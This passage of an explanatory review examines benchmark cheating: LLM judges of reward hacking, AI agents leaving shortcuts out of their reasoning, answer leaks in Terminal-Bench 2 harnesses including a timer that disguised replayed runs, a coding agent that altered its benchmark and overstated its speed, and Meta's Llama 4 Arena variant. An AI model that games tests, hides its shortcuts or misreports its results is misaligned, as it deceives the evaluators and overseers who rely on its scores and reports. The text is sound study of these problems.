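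*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored 91 runs of PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to train a small language model for a particular test. PostTrainBench's auditors had ruled on 90 of the runs and found that in 11 the agent had cheated, by putting test items in the training data or using a forbidden model. The new method flagged 10 of those 11. It missed a run whose saved record lacked the script that made the training data, which no reader could have recovered from the transcript.

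That result measures only missed cases. The results for individual tasks add up to 23 flagged runs, so the method also flagged 13 that the auditors had not found to be cheating. These aren't necessarily mistakes, because the method's rules are broader and also forbid rerunning the same training with different random settings and keeping the version that scores best on the test. But the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The auditors' rulings also may not be human judgments, since PostTrainBench uses a language model to flag cheating, according to Cole, Dimakis and colleagues in *OWE-Bench* (2026).

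The best published accuracy is on RewardHackBench, a collection of 1,000 labelled transcripts for testing judges. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* reports that GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, missed 4 of 370 cases in which the agent exploited the task and wrongly flagged 2 of 158 transcripts without cheating. It also missed 1 of 467 cases in which the harness was the source of the cheating. However, most of the transcripts came from a team that had already catalogued patterns of cheating, and the judge's instructions included decision rules, so the judge may do worse on a kind of cheating that nobody has described yet. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because only 154 of the 1,000 transcripts are labelled clean. Two errors in 158 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 4.5%.

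Small differences in that rate matter when cheating is rare, and models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

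Suppose GPT-5.4-mini is as accurate as it was on RewardHackBench and reviews 1,000 runs by a model that cheats in 0.8% of them. It would catch practically all 8 cheating runs, but it would also flag about 13 of the 992 honest ones, so only about 8 of the 21 flagged runs would involve cheating. The table repeats this calculation for each judge at three of the cheating rates from Gray Swan.

| Judge, with its measured error rates | Correct flags if 0.8% of runs cheat | If 8.0% cheat | If 62.8% cheat |
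|---|---|---|---|
| HackDetect on Frontier Science | 4% | 28% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini on RewardHackBench | 39% | 87% | 99% |

The same judge can therefore be reliable for one model and mostly wrong about another. HackDetect's 94% came from a sample in which about three quarters of the answers were copied. These figures are only illustrations, because a judge's error rates change from one benchmark to the next and the HackDetect row depends on 2 mistakes in 12. They still show why a person should check each flagged run before anyone publishes an accusation, which is not much work with 21 flags in 1,000 transcripts.

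Gray Swan's rates also depend on its choice of tests. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in two of them and never in the rest would score 8%. Its definition of cheating covers more than score inflation. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

Evaluators can avoid depending on a judge by planting the shortcuts themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) modifies existing tasks to include exploits whose use a program can detect. This method reliably counts how often agents use the planted exploits, but it can't measure how often they find shortcuts the evaluator didn't know about.

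### Why auditors count actions

In OWE-Bench, a set of 26 long engineering tasks, auditors count an attempt to cheat when the agent's commands show that it was pursuing the score without doing the work, for example by trying to reconstruct hidden test data. The agent's stated reasoning, where it sometimes explains what it is about to do, can support a finding. Cole and colleagues never require it, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. If they did, a model that wrote down its plans would appear to cheat more than one that did the same things silently.

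Language models read all 2,912 OWE-Bench transcripts, and people checked each finding against the commands, the instructions and the grader. They counted attempts to cheat in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Only eight of those runs had earned any reward, and setting their scores to zero changed no model's rank.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* supports this approach. Every model in the study tried to cheat on some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the models often wrote nothing about it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself when to write out its reasoning, rarely did so when it tried to cheat. Asking the models afterwards was no more reliable, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time.

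Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of its shortcuts. During a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a similar run where the penalty was not applied to the reasoning, the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the change.

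Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same run. If the number of shortcuts rose equally, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 but only 80 of the 126, so an auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a run was honest. Suppose an auditor thinks a run is equally likely to have involved a shortcut or not, and that honest runs never mention one. If the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the probability that the run involved one falls to 10% using the admission rate from the start of Google's run, but only to 27% using the rate from the end. Outside auditors usually don't know whether a developer's training has discouraged a model from making such admissions.

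An explicit admission is much more informative, especially about what the model understood. AISI saw cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Commands alone seldom show whether the model understood that it was cheating. Ten of OWE-Bench's 38 cases came from a task that asked for a program to turn unfamiliar engineering drawings into 3D models. The agents' programs returned stored copies of public examples, or pieces cut from them. Cole and colleagues call these the least clear-cut of their cases. The commands show that the programs didn't do the intended work, but an agent might have thought reusing the examples was allowed.

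## Terminal-Bench 2: answers placed in the agent's harness

A transcript shows what an agent opened but may not show who put it there. This matters on Terminal-Bench 2, where developers enter a model together with their own harness and could give the agent an answer before the run begins. An agent types commands to complete the benchmark's 89 tasks, one of which is to recover a deleted file that contained a password. In 2026, rival developers and a research team called DebugML reported that the harnesses of three entries, Pilot, OB-1 and ForgeCode, had contained tests or solutions.

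Terminal-Bench's organisers distinguish cheating by the submitter from reward hacking by the model. A submitter cheats by altering the benchmark to favour its agent or by giving the agent information about particular tasks, and the organisers then remove the whole submission. A model reward hacks by exploiting a loophole, most often by finding a solution on the internet, and the submission then loses credit only for the runs where this happened.

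| Entry | How the answers reached the agent | Ruling | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, from QuantFlow | The harness uploaded each task's test files | Removed, invited to resubmit | An accident of porting code |
| OB-1, from OpenBlock Labs | The program contained recorded solutions | Removed | Public apology |
| ForgeCode | The agent copied solutions from the internet into its instruction file | Affected runs rescored to zero | Its two posts about its score don't mention it |

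### Pilot's test files

Terminal-Bench grades each task by running tests that the agent isn't supposed to see. Pilot's harness uploaded these tests as part of the agent's setup, and DebugML found that the agent read them in 415 of 429 transcripts (97%).

This shows that the tests were available and that the agent used them, but not how much they raised the score. Some tests contain the expected output, which an agent can copy. Others only check that a program works, so an agent that reads them understands the requirements better but still has to do the task. Rerunning the agent without the test folder would measure the effect on the score.

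QuantFlow told the organisers that the folder was left over from its continuous integration code, the software that automatically tests each new version of a product. This is plausible, because a company that runs the benchmark internally has to load the tests somewhere to grade its own agent. But it doesn't explain why the tests were there before the agent had finished. The 97% is weak evidence either way, since an agent that finds a folder called "tests" will probably open it whether or not its developer meant it to. The agent's instructions would be better evidence, because if they directed it to the folder, the upload would be much harder to call an accident.

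### OB-1's recorded solutions

The most detailed case, against OB-1, came from Monk Z, who works on Ante, a competing agent that had twice ranked first on the leaderboard. In *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (2026), Monk Z examined an archived copy of the OB-1 program when OB-1 was in first place.

The program contained 48 files, each a recording of a successful run on one Terminal-Bench task, with every command and its output. If all 48 tasks belong to Terminal-Bench 2, they make up more than half of that benchmark. The recordings dated from 24 February to 6 March 2026, and the entry appeared on the leaderboard on 7 March.

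The harness received the model's name as a scrambled string, which it unscrambled to get the real model's name, a flag for using a recording, and the task's name. If the flag was set, the harness added a paragraph to the model's instructions telling it where to find the recording and to use it as guidance. It also lowered the model's reasoning effort from the highest setting to medium.

The program then disguised how long the run had taken. If a recording originally took $D$ minutes and the agent had now been running for $t$ minutes, the program waited for

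$$w = fD - t$$

where $f$ was a random number between 0.8 and 1.5. For example, if the recorded run took 10 minutes, the new one took 2 and $f$ came out as 1.2, the program waited another 10 minutes and the run appeared to take 12. If the result was negative, it didn't wait.

The program also included eight guides to particular kinds of task. One listed working attacks on an HTML filter and recommended the best. Monk Z accepts that such guides can be a legitimate part of an agent if the developer discloses them. The organisers' rule is stricter, because it forbids task-specific information even when the developer discloses it. A general skill can be hard to distinguish from task-specific information. A guide to handling binary data would help with many jobs, but the HTML guide appears to have been written for a single task.

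Monk Z's evidence comes from the program's code, which shows what the program could do but not what it did in each leaderboard run. The organisers' ruling and OB-1's apology largely settle what happened in those runs. However, Terminal-Bench describes the solutions as encrypted, while Monk Z found them in readable files in a folder named "trajectories", with only the model name scrambled. The two accounts may refer to different versions. Encrypting the answers would be stronger evidence of concealment than leaving them in files that anyone who unpacked the program could read.

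The size of the inflation is unknown. A successful recording shows that an agent had solved the task at least once, so OB-1 might have solved many of the 48 again without help. But in one recording the agent mentions already having a "reference trajectory", so that run may have relied on an earlier recording.

### Who filled ForgeCode's instruction file

ForgeCode's agent used an instruction file, AGENTS.md, which in several cases contained answers. DebugML classed this as harness-level cheating, the same category as Pilot and OB-1. An auditor who finds answers in an agent's instruction file will naturally suspect the developer.

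Terminal-Bench's organisers describe an earlier step. They say ForgeCode's agent starts each task by creating an AGENTS.md file, and that in multiple instances it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. They rescored those runs to zero and left the entry up, which is their penalty for reward hacking, although their notice lists the case under "Instances of cheating".

If the organisers are right, the model found the answers through its own search, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it looked up fixes on SWE-bench Pro. ForgeCode's developers would still be responsible for a design that searches before starting work and presents the results to the agent as instructions. But adding a search step that can find a solution is much less serious than putting the solution in the harness.

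An auditor could check this by running ForgeCode with the internet blocked. If the answers still appeared in AGENTS.md, they must have come with the software; otherwise, the agent had been fetching them. The prompt for writing the file would then show whether the developers had asked for solutions or only for useful background. Outsiders can read the open-source part of ForgeCode, but the version that reached 78.4% also used a proprietary layer, according to ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 1)*.

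The way auditors label transcripts can hide this distinction. RewardHackBench, Harbor's test of judges, takes most of its transcripts from DebugML. It has separate labels for cheating by the harness and reward hacking by the model. When a transcript has the harness label, Harbor does not score the judge's answer about the model, because it considers the harness leak the root cause. That works for Pilot, whose harness supplied the tests before the model did anything. But if ForgeCode's transcripts have the harness label, a judge gets no credit for noticing that the model fetched the answer.

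### The same model in a clean harness

DebugML estimated how much the instruction file had helped by comparing ForgeCode with the same model running in a clean harness. The comparison lowered ForgeCode's score by 10.1 points, from 81.8% to about 71.7%, which is equivalent to about nine of the 89 tasks.

That difference is hard to interpret because a harness that contains no answers can also raise a score by 10 points or more. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, compared two ordinary harnesses, Codex and Terminus 2, running the same OpenAI models. Switching from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Giving the agents a larger budget for each task closed the gap, so Terminus 2 was probably just slower. The comparison used version 2.1 of the benchmark, which repaired 28 faulty tasks.

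ForgeCode attributes its results to changes of this kind. Its agent initially passed about 25% of the tasks, partly because it kept asking questions when there was no user to answer them. Renaming some of its tools and telling it to proceed without asking raised the pass rate to about 38%. Forcing it to keep a list of unfinished steps raised the rate to 66%, and running easy subtasks in parallel and limiting reasoning time helped raise it to 78.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had reported 68.5% for the same model. ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 2)* reports that compulsory self-checking and clearer tool descriptions then helped the agent reach 81.8% with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

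Some of this is tuning to the test. ForgeCode repeatedly ran Terminal-Bench, looked at the failures and changed the agent. It also studied Terminal-Bench's tasks to decide when to reduce the model's reasoning effort, and chose to do so after ten messages. Many of the changes would help on other work too. The 10-point difference from Google's figure doesn't reliably measure their value, because the runs with Gemini may also have included downloaded solutions.

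Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard result, lists a score of 79.8% in late April 2026, down from 81.8%. Codesota gives no reason for the drop, which may have nothing to do with the organisers' ruling. If the drop came from their rescoring, the answers in the runs they identified had added at most 2 points. In that case, either DebugML counted many more runs as affected than the organisers did, or much of its 10-point difference came from other features of ForgeCode's harness.

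A better test would keep ForgeCode's harness and remove only the step that writes AGENTS.md, or check the file for solutions before the agent sees it. Auditors comparing two harnesses can also leave out any task on which either one exposed the answer. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes an agent that develops its own code, left out such tasks when comparing two harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, because both had found published fixes. This reversed the conclusion the raw scores suggested.

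### Meerkat and patterns across transcripts

The review tools used on Cybench and AutoLab check each transcript separately. They can miss a leak in the harness, because a single transcript in which an agent opens a test file may look like ordinary programming. The leak is easier to notice when hundreds of transcripts from one entry begin the same way. DebugML looked for such patterns with Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts and searches across them.

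An auditor needs transcripts of the same models running in different harnesses to tell whether a pattern comes from the harness or the model. The percentages in this invented example are the shares of runs in which the agent reads a file containing answers.

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 96% | 1% |
| Model Y | 94% | 2% |

Both models read answers in Harness A and almost never in Harness B, so the harness is the likely cause. If Model X often read answers in both harnesses and Model Y did not in either, the cause would more likely be Model X's own behaviour. If only Model X often read answers, and only in Harness A, that would suggest that the harness had made answers reachable and that only this model tended to look for them. Pilot's 415 transcripts fit the first pattern, but runs of the same model in another harness would strengthen the evidence.

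The same pattern can arise without any apparent motive to cheat, as it did in a harness for USACO, a benchmark of 307 programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. DebugML found that the harness had inserted full solutions to 107 of the problems into the prompt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results in this harness for 12 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. These companies' models could not all have put the same solutions into their own prompts, so the leak must have come from the harness.

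The cause was probably a retrieval bug. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that GPT-4's score rose from 8.7% to as much as 20.2% when it could consult material retrieved from other problems and reflect on its own attempts. This kind of retrieval looks for the stored problems most similar to the current one. If the current problem is also in the store and the program fails to exclude it, the program retrieves that problem along with its solution.

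The published scores suggest that some models couldn't make full use of the solutions. The 107 problems make up 34.9% of the benchmark, so a model that copied every solution correctly would score at least 34.9%. Four of the 12 configurations scored lower, and the lowest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a high reasoning setting, scored 26.7%, or about 82 problems. If it received all 107 solutions, it must have failed at least 25 of those problems.

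GPT-5 had the highest score, solving 214 problems (69.7%). Counting all 107 affected problems as failures would lower its score to 34.9%, so the leak inflated it by at most 34.9 points.

The leak does not seem to have favored any company, since the harness gave its solutions to every model. Yang and colleagues, whose wider audit covers the same leaderboard, treat answers supplied by the harness separately from answers in the training data.

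### Concealment, repetition and replies

In all of these cases, a harness or its setup exposed answers to an agent, so we can infer little about intent from that alone.

The waiting timer in OB-1 is the best evidence of an intent to cheat. Waiting can't help an agent solve a task, and on a benchmark with time limits it might cause a failure. The timer's obvious purpose was to make a run that followed a recording look like a normal one. The scrambled model name is weaker evidence, because a company might want to hide its choice of model from competitors. But it is hard to find an innocent reason for including the name of the task and a flag for using a recording. According to Monk Z, someone also removed the relevant files after the submission, but a company might do that to hide evidence or to withdraw a faulty product.

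Nothing comparable has been found about Pilot. The test files kept their usual folder name, and the transcripts showed the agent reading them. Someone trying to deceive the organisers would have had good reason to hide both. This supports QuantFlow's explanation but doesn't prove it, because an inexperienced cheat might not have tried to hide them.

An earlier OB-1 submission had also broken the leaderboard's rules. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that OpenBlock Labs gave its agent 30 minutes for every task in the original version of the benchmark, although most tasks had a limit of 5 minutes. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, left 2 unchanged and shortened it for 3. A developer seeking only an advantage would have had no reason to shorten any limits. The organisers concluded that the company had acted in good faith. It resubmitted with the correct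 limits within about a day and was again in first place.

That episode is therefore poor evidence that OpenBlock Labs tends to cheat. But it makes ignorance a less convincing defence in 2026, because the company had already lost its place on the leaderboard once and knew that the organisers checked whether entries followed the rules.

The developers' replies don't help much either, because a dishonest company that has been caught has as much reason to apologise or explain as an honest one that finds a mistake. QuantFlow's explanation is useful mainly because someone could check it against the company's internal testing code and the history of changes to its submission, which should show whether the upload of the tests was left over from the older system. OB-1's apology is good evidence that its program contained the solutions, but without an account of who added them and why, it is weaker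 evidence of what the company's leaders knew.

### Could coding agents have built the harnesses?

Another suggestion is that the developers' own coding agents built the cheating into the harnesses without being told to. A developer might tell an agent to raise the company's Terminal-Bench score, leave it running, and submit the result without reading the code.

Coding agents sometimes behave this way. *The benchmarkpocalypse* describes how Luu left an agent in a loop for a month to build a program that searches text for patterns, with instructions not to overfit to the benchmark. The agent reported that its program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading one, but on a separate set of tests it was about ten times slower, not counting cases that took too long to finish. Luu later found that the agent had changed how the benchmark ran. With that corrected, the program was 1.5 times slower than its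 rival even on the original benchmark. In one test, the agent's code returned the number of matches without reading the text.

The suggestion is plausible for Pilot, where one misplaced upload step would be enough, but less convincing for OB-1. An agent could have written the timer and the code for loading recordings, but Luu's agent didn't build anything to hide its shortcuts from outsiders. People at the company also had several chances to notice during ten days of recordings and a submission the next day. The suggestion could still be true of OB-1, since a developer who never reads the code could miss the timer. The company's prompts and the history of changes to its code would show who asked for the timer and whether anyone reviewed it.

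Even if an agent wrote the code, the company chose to submit it. Developers can check their own transcripts before submitting, as *Ouroboros* did. In one successful Terminal-Bench run, its agent put content directly into a web server's folder without completing the publishing system that the task asked for. *Ouroboros* removed that run from its reported score and found no run in which the agent opened the tests or a reference solution.

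Terminal-Bench's organisers now require a transcript for every successful run and use a language model to check the transcripts for reward hacking. Submitters can challenge its findings. Terminal-Bench 3.0 also grades the work in a separate container and tells agents not to look for solutions online, an instruction its makers call "surprisingly effective". Such an instruction would not have stopped OB-1, because its harness told it to read the solutions. The required transcripts might have exposed the recordings, but the submitter's own harness produces the transcripts, and a developer who can add a false delay to a run can also leave things out of them.

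## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: choosing and tuning a version for the test

A developer can also raise a score without giving a model any answers, by building several versions of it and entering the one that suits the test. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that an unreleased version had earned on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by human votes.

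### How votes become a ranking

Anyone can type a question on the Chatbot Arena site. Two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast after that don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. There is no answer key, so the score measures which answers visitors prefer.

A simple win rate would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. The organisers therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength $\pi$ and assumes that chatbot $i$ beats chatbot $j$ with probability

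$$P(i > j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

If A is twice as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C, then A is three times as strong as C and should beat it 75% of the time, even if voters never compare the two directly. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points, with 400 points for a tenfold difference in strength. A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

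Companies can also test unreleased models on the site under code names and see the results privately.

### The version Meta entered

Meta's launch message, which Willison (2025) reproduces, promoted Llama 4 Maverick for its performance relative to its cost. It cited "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417, the second-highest score on the leaderboard. Meta disclosed that this version was experimental but used its score to promote a different model.

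The leaderboard's organisers, then called LMArena, objected within days. In a statement quoted by Willison, they said Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of that version's contests. The Decoder (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

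The experimental version's score of 1417 came from real votes and may have been fair for that version. It was inflated only as a measure of the released Maverick.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed in *Mark Zuckerberg*, a late April 2025 podcast interview with Patel, that the company could tune a model for the leaderboard. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released model had "no tuning for that at all". Patel said the released model ranked 35th by then.

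Meta denied a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes the anonymous post that started the rumour. The post's writer claimed to have resigned over the practice and to have asked to be left out of the technical report. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI at Meta, replied that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that". According to VentureBeat, he blamed the model's uneven quality on services that had not yet set it up properly. That could explain bad answers on some websites, but a simpler explanation for the gap on Chatbot Arena is that LMArena had tested two different models.

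### What LeCun's statement adds

In an interview published by the Financial Times in January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* paraphrases this remark, so its exact wording is less certain than its substance.

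LeCun's statement is better evidence than the anonymous post because LeCun spoke under a real name and was senior enough to have heard what happened. But LeCun didn't lead the Llama 4 team and, according to The Decoder, had almost no involvement with Meta's language models after the first Llama. Neither account of the interview explains how LeCun knew. The statement would be strong evidence if the people who ran the tests had described them to LeCun, but it would add nothing if LeCun was repeating what the press had reported in April.

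LeCun also had reasons to be critical. A reorganisation had made him report to Alexandr Wang, a newly hired executive, and Fortune (2025) describes a deeper disagreement over Meta's focus on language models, which LeCun doubts will ever reason and plan like people. He was leaving to start a company to develop an alternative, and it was seeking a $3.5 billion valuation (Smith, 2025). But "fudged a little bit" is mild for someone trying to damage a former employer, and the remark reflects badly on a company where he had spent more than a decade.

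The main problem with LeCun's statement is that it is vague. It may mean only that Meta used the experimental version on Chatbot Arena and the released version everywhere else, which was already publicly known. Or it may mean that Meta picked different versions for several benchmarks and published the results as if they came from one model, which would be a new and more serious allegation. His wording fits either reading, so it is little help in choosing between them.

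Meta published the released model's weights, so an auditor could test the more serious reading by rerunning Meta's other benchmarks under the same settings. If the released model matched Meta's published scores, the auditor would have little reason to suspect substitution on those benchmarks. If it fell well short on several, substitution would be more likely, though the auditor would first have to rule out differences in prompts or harnesses.

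Neither reading contradicts Al-Dahle's denial, because a company can enter a different model for each test without training any of them on the questions. Fortune (2026) still cited the denial in July 2026, and LeCun didn't mention training on test sets in his reported remarks.

LeCun also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. This might mean that Zuckerberg hadn't approved the approach, but he could also have been upset simply because Llama 4 had disappointed its users.

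### The 27 private variants

Meta had tried many versions on Chatbot Arena before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of the site's contests from January to March 2025 and looked for models under code names. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in March, and 10 to Google. Meta's total was 43 with the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images included. They found no private variants from academic labs.

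Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models in the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few contests. They also had no access to the private variants' final scores, so their count of those variants shows that Meta could have picked the highest scorer, but not that it did.

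LMArena disputed much of the study. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge that an "unstated policy" favored large companies. LMArena said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January, including those that interpret images, and that this was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested.

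LMArena is right that its policy of testing unreleased models was public. The organizers, then called LMSYS, had published rules for it over a year earlier (LMSYS, 2024). But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that companies could test multiple variants. A small developer reading the existing rules might not have realized that it could enter 27 variants.

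The organisers also replied that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, so a company can't simply report its highest test score. Willison was disappointed by this answer because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

### The gain from publishing the best of N

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it contains some random error, and the highest score is likely to be one that the error raised.

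Suppose Meta's 27 variants were equally good and each score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance that all 27 errors fall below some level $t$ is the chance that one does, multiplied by itself 27 times:

$$P(\text{best error} < t) = \Phi(t/10)^{27}$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. This equals one half when $\Phi(t/10) = 0.5^{1/27} \approx 0.975$, which gives a $t$ of about 19.5 points. The average is slightly higher than this median, because the best error is occasionally very large. For $N$ variants and an error of $\sigma$ points, the expected excess is

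$$E[\text{best}] - \text{true score} = c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the average highest value among $N$ standard normal draws. For 27 draws it is almost exactly 2.0, so the best variant is expected to score 20 points too high. With 2 variants the excess would be 5.6 points, with 10 it would be 15.4, and with 50 it would be 22.5. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so.

An error of 10 points is realistic for a short private test, since 1,200 votes between evenly matched models would produce an error of about that size. Singh and colleagues also measured the effect directly by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly objected that the scores' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. Choosing the higher score is misleading for the same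 reason, because the copies were identical and the extra 17 points could only be luck.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues summarize their simulation in one place as showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and in another as about 50 from 20. Both figures can't describe the same simulation, because 20 variants should produce a larger gain than 10. LMArena points out that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ in strength, which the researchers set arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies an error of about 5 points, close to the 6 or so that 3,000 votes should give.

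Real differences between the variants would explain most of the disagreement. Suppose the variants' real scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the random error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 14.1 points ($\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$), and the best of 27 is expected to score about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is real and half is luck. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected lead is about 45 points, of which 36 are real and 9 are luck. Larger real differences increase the gain from selection and reduce the share of it that is due to luck. LMArena's figure of 11 points includes only luck, whereas a simulated gain of 50 or 100 points must consist mostly of real differences between the variants.

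LMArena argues that such differences are a good thing because testing helps a company find its best model, but the model that wins the most votes may not be the best for every task. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, and the versions scored 1097 and 1059. A company choosing by votes would take the first, although the second might be better at tasks that visitors rarely ask about.

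New votes also reduce the effect of luck on a model's score, provided the same model stays on the site. If a model collects as many votes after its release as it did in private, luck inflates its combined score by about half as much as it inflated the original. New votes couldn't correct the score of Llama 4's experimental version, because Meta released a different version.

Luck is also unlikely to explain most of Llama 4's fall. Cohere's models had about one competitor every four points around their scores. If models were packed as closely near the top, a drop of 30 places would be about 120 points, far more than the 20 expected from choosing among 27 equally good variants. The conversion is rough, but the result fits LMArena's description of a model that Meta had customized to please voters.

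### Practice with Arena conversations

A private test also gives a company data. Singh and colleagues note that a company running its own model for the site sees every question sent to it. They also note that Cohere raised the share of questions it collected from 5.9% to 19.4% by entering three variants instead of one. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allows the organisers to share up to 20% of a test's votes with the developer.

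To test whether this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same number of examples. Conversations from Chatbot Arena made up none of the first copy's examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. The rest were ordinary examples of following instructions, mathematics, code and other languages. Each copy then answered 500 questions from ArenaHard, a test made from Chatbot Arena questions, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

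| Training examples from Chatbot Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model had learned to do better on the leaderboard but had not improved in general.

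LMArena replied that ArenaHard differs from Chatbot Arena because it uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore can't show how many points the training would add on the real leaderboard. The comparison to MMLU also has a problem, because training on real conversations might make a model more helpful to everyone who chats with it, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect that. To help distinguish a better chatbot from one fitted to the leaderboard, researchers could train another copy on conversations from a different chatbot and ask people who don't use Chatbot Arena to judge the answers.

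Training on past Chatbot Arena questions also exposes a model to some of the test questions themselves, because visitors repeat one another. Of the questions that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company that trained on December's questions would therefore have trained on some of January's, even if it did not intend to train on the test.

### Which of these is cheating?

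These methods raise a score in different ways, and so they respond differently when the same version gets new votes.

| What the developer does | Source of the extra points | After new votes |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the best of many test scores | Luck | They fade |
| Tunes the model's style to voters | Answers that voters prefer | They remain |
| Trains on similar conversations | Practice with the type of question | Most remain |
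| Trains on the test's own questions | Familiarity with those questions | They remain only where visitors repeat the questions |

The clearest case of cheating is knowingly training on a test's questions and presenting the score as performance on unseen questions. Whether the other three count as cheating is debatable.

Developers normally choose the best of several candidate models. Reporting the score that decided the choice is misleading because luck may have raised it. Testing the winner again would remove this bias and would take little effort. A company that publishes the original score without mentioning the other 26 misleads its readers, though it may not have broken any rule and may not understand the statistics.

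Tuning to voters' tastes is harder to condemn, because Chatbot Arena exists to measure what people prefer. If Meta had released the experimental version, its users would have received the kind of answers that voters liked, including the emoticons. One could still object that a friendly style can win votes for a worse answer, but the stronger complaint is that Meta advertised the version it released alongside the experimental version's score.

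Practice is the most widely accepted of the three, and some benchmarks provide material for it. GSM8K, for example, came with thousands of training problems. Practice becomes a problem when readers take the score as evidence of a broader skill, or when only some competitors have the practice material. Singh and colleagues estimate that companies with proprietary models received 61.4% of Chatbot Arena's data, which leaves 38.6% for open models of all kinds. LMArena's own figure for open models is similar, at 40.9%.

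The rules are now stricter about swapping models after a test than about testing several and choosing one. Under the policy that Arena, as the organisation is now called, last updated in April 2026, a company that wants a score listed before its model's full public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Companies may still test multiple variants, but Arena marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

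Meta's disclosure counts somewhat against an intent to deceive, since a company trying to hide the switch would hardly have put the word "experimental" in its launch message. OB-1's developers, by contrast, had gone as far as adding a false delay. But Meta's tuning was clearly deliberate, and it is uncertain whether the company expected readers to notice the difference between the two versions.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

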